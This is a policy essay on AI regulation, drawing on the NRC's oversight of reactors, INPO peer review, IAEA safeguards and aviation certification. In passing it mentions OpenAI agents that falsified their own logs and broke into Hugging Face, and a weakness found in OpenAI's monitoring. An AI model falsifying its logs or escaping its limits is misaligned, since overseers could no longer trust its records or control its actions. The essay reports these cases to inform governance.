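Suppose a broken backup pump raises the frequency from 2 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000. If the pump stays broken for a year, the increase is 5 in 100,000 and the finding is Yellow. If the operator repairs it after five weeks, about a tenth of a year, the increase averaged over the year is 5 in 1,000,000 and the finding is White. Operators therefore benefit from discovering faults early. A second scale covers large early releases of radiation, with thresholds ten times lower.

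The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) describes risk models as approximations and warns staff never to accept a result without understanding its assumptions. Experienced inspectors need another 18 to 24 months of training before they can run the models. For some subjects, such as security and emergency planning, the NRC relies partly on expert judgement. Its staff must justify rating a finding above Green, but they don't have to prove every assumption.

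The colours then feed into what the NRC calls its Action Matrix, together with performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. This is the version in the manual that the NRC (2026) issued in May:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Basic inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | The operator analyses the causes, and the NRC reviews the analysis in an extra inspection |
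| 3 | One Yellow | The NRC also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | A much larger inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, and written commitments that the operator must fulfil before it can leave the column |
| 5 | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

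The NRC can also order a shutdown while a plant is in Column 4. Most of the matrix leaves officials little room for favouritism, because everyone knows in advance what a Yellow finding leads to. But Column 5 has no numerical threshold, so the most serious decision, whether to place a plant there, depends on judgement.

### Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, contractors at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, dropped a stator, the heavy stationary part of a generator. The accident killed one worker, injured eight and damaged safety equipment for both reactors. Almost a year later, the NRC provisionally rated its findings Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2. In June 2014 it settled on Yellow for both, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

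One Yellow finding puts a reactor in Column 3. In January 2015 the plant received another Yellow finding because its operator, Entergy, had failed to build and maintain proper flood barriers around safety equipment. On 4 March the NRC moved both reactors to Column 4.

Early the next year, 27 inspectors spent about 3,800 hours examining the plant. Dricks (2016), an NRC spokesman, summarised their 243-page report. The inspectors found only problems of very low significance and concluded that the plant was operating safely. But they traced its decline largely to management and to staff cuts in 2007 and 2013. Entergy had reduced preventive maintenance and let unfinished work pile up, and many experienced employees had left. The company had also commissioned an outside assessment of its safety culture, and the NRC's team checked whether that assessment was good enough. Entergy then made written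 commitments, which the NRC checked every quarter, and the plant returned to normal oversight in 2018.

The extra oversight was thorough but came late. The plant's decline began around 2007, and it reached Column 4 eight years later, after a fatal accident. An AI regulator that waits for serious findings would also act late. To act sooner, it could also track early signs of decline, such as the number of experienced people on a developer's safety team and the number of known faults waiting for a fix.

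### What has changed since 2025

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its inspections more efficient, and the 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners' first large change was to how White findings count. Previously, three White findings in one area put a plant in Column 3. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision in January that White findings no longer add up in this way, and that those an operator identifies itself no longer count in the matrix.

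Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, had argued that the old rule made little practical difference because no plant had reached Column 3 through White findings alone since 2015. But the rule may have been working, if operators fixed problems after a second White finding to avoid a third.

In March, NRC commissioners approved a cut in inspections. Together with other recent and planned changes, it reduces the basic inspection programme at a typical plant by 38%, from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. Teams will inspect engineering every three years instead of every year (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The NRC is also due to phase out its own mock attacks, which test plants' guards, by 2028. Operators will then run them while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

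Since 18 May, new screening rules have also made it easier to classify a problem as minor, and minor problems do not count as findings. For example, a problem is minor if the safety system keeps working without repairs or other remedies, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Operators must still fix minor problems, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) stresses, but the public will see fewer findings.

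The case for the cuts rests on 25 years of data. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60%. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have happened at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Findings above Green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than before. These figures are good evidence that reactors are safer. The fall in findings is the weakest evidence, because the NRC also changed its security thresholds during that time, and because fewer inspections will produce fewer findings whether or not plants improve.

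The data also can't show whether plants will stay as safe with fewer inspections. An NRC employee formally objected to the new screening rules, but the agency has not published the objection. The NRC plans to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines. It would learn more by first cutting inspection hours at a random half of the plants and comparing the two groups.

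A good rating can also be wrong. The NRC put 90 reactors in Column 1 for 2025, five in Column 2 and none in a worse column, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a good rating in early 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of its reactor lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

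### Operators that inspect and insure each other

The American nuclear industry also checks itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined.

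About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The rating goes to the company's chief executive and stays confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. A poor rating also raises insurance premiums, because the mutual company that insures the plants against damage considers INPO's ratings when it sets them.

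Operators also share liability for harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs above that. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, but the cap leaves the public exposed to the costs of the worst accidents.

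INPO works best when a regulator backs it. For years during the 1980s, it knew that the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was poorly managed and repeatedly criticised it, but the criticism had little effect and INPO could not close the plant. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the owner's top executives left the following year.

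The industry became far more reliable after INPO's founding. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators earn more when their reactors keep running, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Critics object that people who live near a plant can't see its INPO rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that the industry had supplied voluntarily. The industry argues that employees speak more freely to colleagues when their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This secrecy is reasonable while the NRC publishes its own findings, but less so as the NRC inspects less. The commissioners want staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO after the 2028 assessment, and they should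 ask then whether the public is still learning enough.

### What would work for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it can show that a policy would not transfer.

Failure rates are the largest difference. The NRC can estimate the effect of a broken pump because pumps have long records and the laws of physics don't change. Nobody can calculate how much a faulty chemistry filter raises the chance of a nerve-agent attack. But the NRC doesn't always need a calculation. If one containment valve fails and another valve in line with it still works, its screening rules can rate the finding Green. An AI regulator could similarly count the safeguards that remained. Suppose Corvid's filter fails:

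| Colour | What was left when the filter failed |
|---|---|
| Green | Another safeguard, which auditors had tested, would have stopped a dangerous answer |
| White | Another safeguard was working, but nobody had tested it against this kind of request |
| Yellow | Nothing would have stopped a dangerous answer, though nobody is known to have received one |
| Red | Somebody received a dangerous answer |

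An auditor could assign these colours without estimating the probability of an attack. Two safeguards that depend on the same AI model should count as one, because the same trick may defeat both. White findings should also accumulate, as they did at the NRC until this year. Because there is so little experience of AI accidents, repeated small failures are some of the best evidence of how well a company is run.

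The NRC's new leniency towards operators that identify their own White findings is worth copying for AI, since it rewards companies for looking for problems. Gavrilas estimates that about 20% of past White findings would have qualified, although old reports often don't make clear who found the problem. To qualify under a similar policy, an AI developer would therefore have to record that it had found a problem before the auditor arrived.

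The pace of AI progress is a greater obstacle. Reactors change slowly, so the NRC can aim to assign a final colour within 255 days. If AI progressed at the rate METR estimated in November, the length of tasks it can complete would grow about fivefold in that time. It would grow more than eightyfold in 23 months, the time between the dropped stator and the plant's move to Column 4. An AI regulator should therefore assign a provisional colour within days, apply the extra oversight at once, and correct the colour later if necessary.

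Because there are few frontier AI developers, inspecting them would take few people. The NRC's old programme of 2,012 hours a year was roughly one person's full-time work, and giving each of six developers that much attention would take about seven inspectors. By comparison, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had six days on site, which is less than 200 hours in total if each worked ten hours a day. But an AI inspector can't learn much by walking around a building, and would need the legal right to read logs and question staff. Six companies also provide too little experience to show which kinds of fault lead to accidents, whereas American reactors had run for more than 2,000 reactor-years by the time the NRC cut its inspections.

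Frontier developers don't share liability, but a law could make them. If each of the six owed up to $5 billion after any one of them caused a catastrophe, the victims would have a fund of up to $30 billion, and Google's directors would have a reason to ask how OpenAI guards its models. The contributions would need to rise with a company's size, or a single accident at another company could bankrupt the smallest developer.

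The common interest that holds INPO together is weaker in AI. In 1979 most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they could help another company's plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's setback can benefit the others. They still share some consequences, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to bills that would bind its rivals too. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan could therefore begin with peer reviews of security and containment, where an accident would hurt them all and the reviewers would learn little about future products. It should have to send its ratings to a regulator, even if they stay confidential, because a company with poor ratings could otherwise ignore them, as Peach Bottom's operator did.

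### The cost of caution

Many people in the nuclear industry conclude from its history that regulation made reactors too slow and expensive to build. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest US nuclear operator, calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a think tank's count of only two plants approved under the previous rules since 1989.

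After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to reactors that were already under construction, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. Caution also led to deaths where utilities burned coal instead of using nuclear power, because the air pollution killed people every year. The NRC's statistics don't include those deaths.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate, and started about seven years late. Most of the problems came after licensing, when the builders struggled with a new design and the main contractor went bankrupt. Cheap natural gas made many of the other projects unattractive. Regulation raised the cost of nuclear power, but faster licensing alone would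 not have got the other 12 reactors built.

The objection to slow licensing is stronger for AI than for reactors. A reactor can earn money for 60 years, so a two-year review takes up a small part of its working life. A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, and even a review that met the NRC's new 18-month limit would take longer than that. As with audits, it would make more sense to license the developer than to hold up every model. Corvid would have to prove once that its controls work, and inspectors would then check that it keeps using them. Officials should also avoid the NRC's mistake after Three Mile Island by fixing the requirements before a training run starts and changing them midway only for a serious new danger.

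## Regulating across borders: inspection on the atomic-energy model and its alternatives

The NRC's powers end at the American border. A dangerous model can do harm far from the country that trained it, so a government that supervises its own developers well is still exposed to careless ones abroad. The developers it supervises will also complain that foreign rivals escape the cost of compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for a global regulator, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay that argues against the idea.

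### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its inspectors run the *safeguards*, a system of checks meant to reveal whether a government is putting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The checks have six parts:

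1. The government declares what it has. It sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and an itemised list of the material there.
2. The operator keeps accounts. The opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what is there now.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material. They count items, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it.
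5. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data and published research.
6. If a government breaks its obligations, the IAEA's board, made up of 35 countries, can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) credits the system's success to the overlap between these sources. A government that falsifies its accounts also has to avoid detection by the cameras, the laboratory and the satellites.

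In 2024 IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. They plan their work around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The detection goals are the IAEA's standard ones, which it can relax for countries that have given it wider access.

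| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

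The goals leave little margin, because a country with plutonium metal and a hidden workshop could shape it into weapon parts in ten days, and inspectors might not notice the loss until nearly three weeks after that.

Accounting is also less exact for liquids and powders than for fuel rods. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the operator could remove a little at a time and attribute the loss to measurement error. Inspectors at such a plant therefore need cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as good accounts.

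### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked the material governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. National governments held what little extra information existed, according to an IAEA account of the search that followed.

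The IAEA and its member countries then spent about five years redesigning the system, as *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* recounts. The result, in 1997, was the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its ordinary safeguards agreement. It covers the whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site and take samples from the surroundings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they must give at least two hours' notice for certain inspections of declared facilities and at least 24 hours' notice for locations that the country hasn't declared.

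The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the countries with full safeguards. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared, because it was still looking for signs of anything undeclared. The IAEA had found no problem in either group, so that finding alone would not show the difference.

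An AI inspectorate could repeat the mistake of nuclear inspections in Iraq by visiting only the data centres on a developer's list. It would need short-notice access to unlisted buildings from the start, because governments are unlikely to grant it later without a scandal.

### Iran: detection without enforcement

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation.

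IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that, as a result, the agency had told Iran by the end of July 2025 that a check of this uranium was overdue. Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency's inspectors could not go in to see whether the uranium was still there.

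On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Council action, so action is unlikely, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November, 17 months after the bombing, the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

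The IAEA promptly noticed that information was missing, but it has no power of its own to restore access once a state has cut it off. An AI inspectorate that reported to the Security Council would have the same weakness, and the problem would be worse if it had to report the United States or China, because either could veto action against itself.

The IAEA also checks little in those two countries. Both are among the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, which offer selected civilian sites for inspection and may withdraw material from safeguards. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect countries with no frontier developer but not the two that matter most. Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for rivals that have to check each other.

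### Advice on reactor safety

The IAEA has much less authority over nuclear safety than over weapons. It publishes safety standards, which are mostly advisory, and sends teams of experts to review a plant or a regulator when a government invites them. Governments that have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1990s agreement, also report to each other every three years and answer questions, but a poor report carries no penalty. National regulators such as the NRC decide whether to close an unsafe reactor.

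Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" should therefore explain which of these jobs they mean. Governments could agree on the advisory job fairly quickly, and it would help countries with few experts, but it would not stop a developer that ignored the advice.

### What an AI inspector would count

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. Advanced chips are the only close equivalent among the inputs to a frontier model. They are physical objects, and a developer needs thousands of them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

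A rough calculation gives the equivalent of a significant quantity. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in a month with 96,000 chips, in three months with 32,000, or in a year with 7,900. Inspectors would only have to watch very large data centres if they could detect a forbidden run within a month, but would have to watch much smaller ones too if they needed a year.

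Inspectors could also keep accounts of chips as they do of plutonium. Suppose that manufacturers have sold a million advanced chips into a country. Inspectors find 930,000 in declared data centres, and owners prove that they scrapped 40,000. The other 30,000 would be almost enough for a secret three-month run, so the accounts would have to be accurate to about 3%. That is realistic for new chips with serial numbers but difficult for chips already smuggled. Electricity records could help to find a secret cluster, since 32,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

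There are four main objections to treating chips like fissile material:

- *Software copies freely.* After training, a model is a file, and a thief can copy it without needing another training run. Hatz notes that nuclear material has no direct parallel to this. Running a model for millions of users still takes many chips, but a small group can do harm with far fewer.
- *Developers need less hardware every year.* If the computing needed for a given ability halved annually, the three-month cluster would shrink from 32,000 chips to 4,000 in three years. It would then draw about 6 megawatts, no more than a large factory.
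- *A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing.* The same data centre can answer customers on Monday and train a new model on Tuesday. A satellite image would look the same on both days.
- *Private companies lead the field.* The IAEA deals with governments, which controlled most nuclear technology in the 1950s.

The last is the weakest, because private companies own many reactors today and governments apply the safeguards to them through national law. The first two are much more serious. Chip accounts could help enforce a limit on the largest training runs for some years, but they could not stop an existing model from spreading, and the limit would have to fall as methods improved.

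Krawec compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and rated how feasible each version was. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware rated low, because no existing body could demand one. A public database of announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments rated high, because independent researchers could build it without permission. The database would be useful, but it would mostly contain what developers chose to reveal, and a secret project would leave few entries.

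### What people use the nuclear comparison for

Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison often fail to address each other's arguments because they use the comparison for different purposes. Hatz sorts the 43 works in the review into four groups by subject: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The IAEA comes up often in the work on institutions, but most of the writers who analyse it as a model also stress its limits.

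Some works that Hatz reviews borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. One proposal adapts mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Other works draw warnings from nuclear history, or use it to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before, such as giving an international body a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

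The critics' best argument is that AI gives inspectors no obvious line to police. The AI Frontiers essay points out that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. A model slightly behind the best is still very useful, so countries would gain from cheating a little. The essay also describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which only works if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and predicts that China will learn to make advanced chips. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, adds that countries have to agree on a threat before they act against it together.

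Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, doubts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was ever so clear. She notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran, for instance, had to bargain over the cap on enrichment, which they set at 3.67%. Röhrlich also finds that governments adopted the safeguards they were willing to accept, which were not always the most reliable, and took more than a decade after 1945 to set up the first international nuclear authority.

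I agree with the critics that a global system is unlikely to control AI in general. Most of their objections apply only partly to a limit on a few very large training runs, which is a much narrower aim. But Stewart's point applies fully. The break-in at Hugging Face gave governments a shared example of losing control of AI agents, but it killed nobody and hasn't produced anything like the fear of nuclear war.

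### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States, then the only country with nuclear bombs, would not give them up until the controls were working.

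The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up the veto. In December, ten countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The works that Hatz reviews attribute the failure to causes including the start of the Cold War, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT succeeded two decades later, on this account, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

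An AI agreement would fail for the same reason if the leading country kept using its most capable models while everyone else stopped training. The two sides could avoid this by taking small matching steps, such as each declaring one data centre and then opening it to the other. Baruch's demand about the veto was reasonable, as Iran shows, but the Soviet Union's refusal was enough to defeat it, and all five permanent members still have a veto. Penalties that each country can impose alone, such as refusing to sell chips, are more realistic.

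### Inspectors inside each other's laboratories

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training until developers could build much more powerful systems safely.

Enforcing detailed limits would take more than counting chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier developers. They could enter the buildings, question staff and read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. They could then check, for example, whether a company was letting AI systems do AI research on their own. Chip sales, satellite images and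 electricity use would help them look for projects the host had hidden.

Unlike AAL-4, the audit level that Brundage and colleagues reserve for agreements between rivals, the plan needs no new inventions. But the inspectors would depend on logs, and some of OpenAI's agents found ways to falsify their own logs. Inspectors on site can catch many tricks, but probably not all those of a government determined to cheat.

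Secrecy is the greater difficulty, because an inspector with access to everything could simply read what AI companies know. The proposal's defence is that states can already steal most of it. That may be true, but stealing takes time and can fail. The proposal also cites the decades in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads. The host could cover those warheads to hide their design, so the precedent supports counting chips much better than it supports reading a rival's code.

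Chatham House, a British think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States sees no reason to bind its leading companies through a treaty, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model files and training methods. Narrower access might be acceptable, such as letting inspectors run agreed searches on the host's own machines and leave with only the answers. METR and Redwood worked under similarly tight restrictions when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system.

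If either country refused inspection, the proposal's fallback is pressure through chip exports, sabotage or cyberattacks. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites shows the risk of relying on force, because it damaged the sites but also ended the inspections that could have shown where the uranium was.

### Certifying regulators, as in aviation

Governments could instead check each other's regulators and leave each regulator to oversee the companies in its own country. In aviation, a UN body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets minimum standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines. It can't punish a country that does badly, but other countries can. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating because the Mexican regulator fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes to the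 United States but couldn't add any until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether a country has adequate AI rules and enforces them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries advanced chips.

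Suppose Heron, the largest of the imaginary developers, moves its training to a country with no frontier law. Under this scheme, Heron would lose its customers in every member country and could not buy more chips. The host country would have a strong reason to pass such a law, and no foreign inspector would need to read Heron's code.

The scheme works best against small countries. Mexico needed the American market far more than American airlines needed Mexico. If the United States failed its assessment, European governments probably wouldn't enforce the result, because that would cut their own companies off from most of the best models. China could train models for its large home market and increasingly use its own chips. Certification could still stop developers from moving to lightly regulated countries, but it would not settle the rivalry between the United States and China.

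A certifier also has to check how a country enforces its law. New York's hiring law would have looked sound to anyone who didn't ask how often the city enforced it. The certifier should therefore repeat a sample of the national regulator's audits and see whether it reaches the same findings.

### Recognising each other's audits

Countries that already trust each other can share audits. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer undergoes one audit of its quality system, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the result. An AI developer could similarly let one team gather evidence for several governments.

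The governments would still have to draw their own conclusions where their laws require different checks. Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer followed its own framework, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for outsiders to test the model, so passing the Illinois audit should not excuse Heron from that testing.

Recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake. Aviation authorities around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and Europe carried out its own review before letting it fly again. A government that accepts foreign AI audits should keep enough testers to repeat an audit itself, and the legal power to stop accepting foreign audits immediately.

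National AI institutes are the natural place for those testers. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The members have jointly tested models to compare their methods, which helps make results comparable across countries. But the network has no power to enter a company, and China wasn't among the founders.

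### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the main international initiatives of autumn 2026 lets one country check another.

| Initiative | What it contains | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| US–China summits, September and November | A dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents, and general support for guardrails and human control | None announced |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Partial: outsiders may test models, but nobody checks that signatories keep their promises |
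| UN Secretary-General's request, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year | Independent oversight is part of the request, but countries have not designed it |

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. It provides for outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model.

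Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Governments could meet the deadline by agreeing on general principles and leaving inspection for later, but the result might then be no easier to verify than the Paris Call.

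The talks between Washington and Beijing matter most because the two governments oversee most frontier developers. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported on the dialogue and the incident channel. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the written statements after the talks included no such agreement, so the two sides could later disagree about what they had promised.

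The incident channel could be useful even without inspections. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each government would decide what to report, and the other would learn of a hidden incident only through its own intelligence gathering.

Chatham House thinks that lasting AI rules may come only after a crisis. Governments would then need inspection methods that already worked, and they can test some before they agree on any limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they did not bring it into force, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure an explosion, and the treaty took effect in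 1990. The United States and China could run a similar trial for AI, in which each opens one data centre to the other's inspectors for two weeks. The host would secretly start a training run among its ordinary work, and the inspectors would try to find it.
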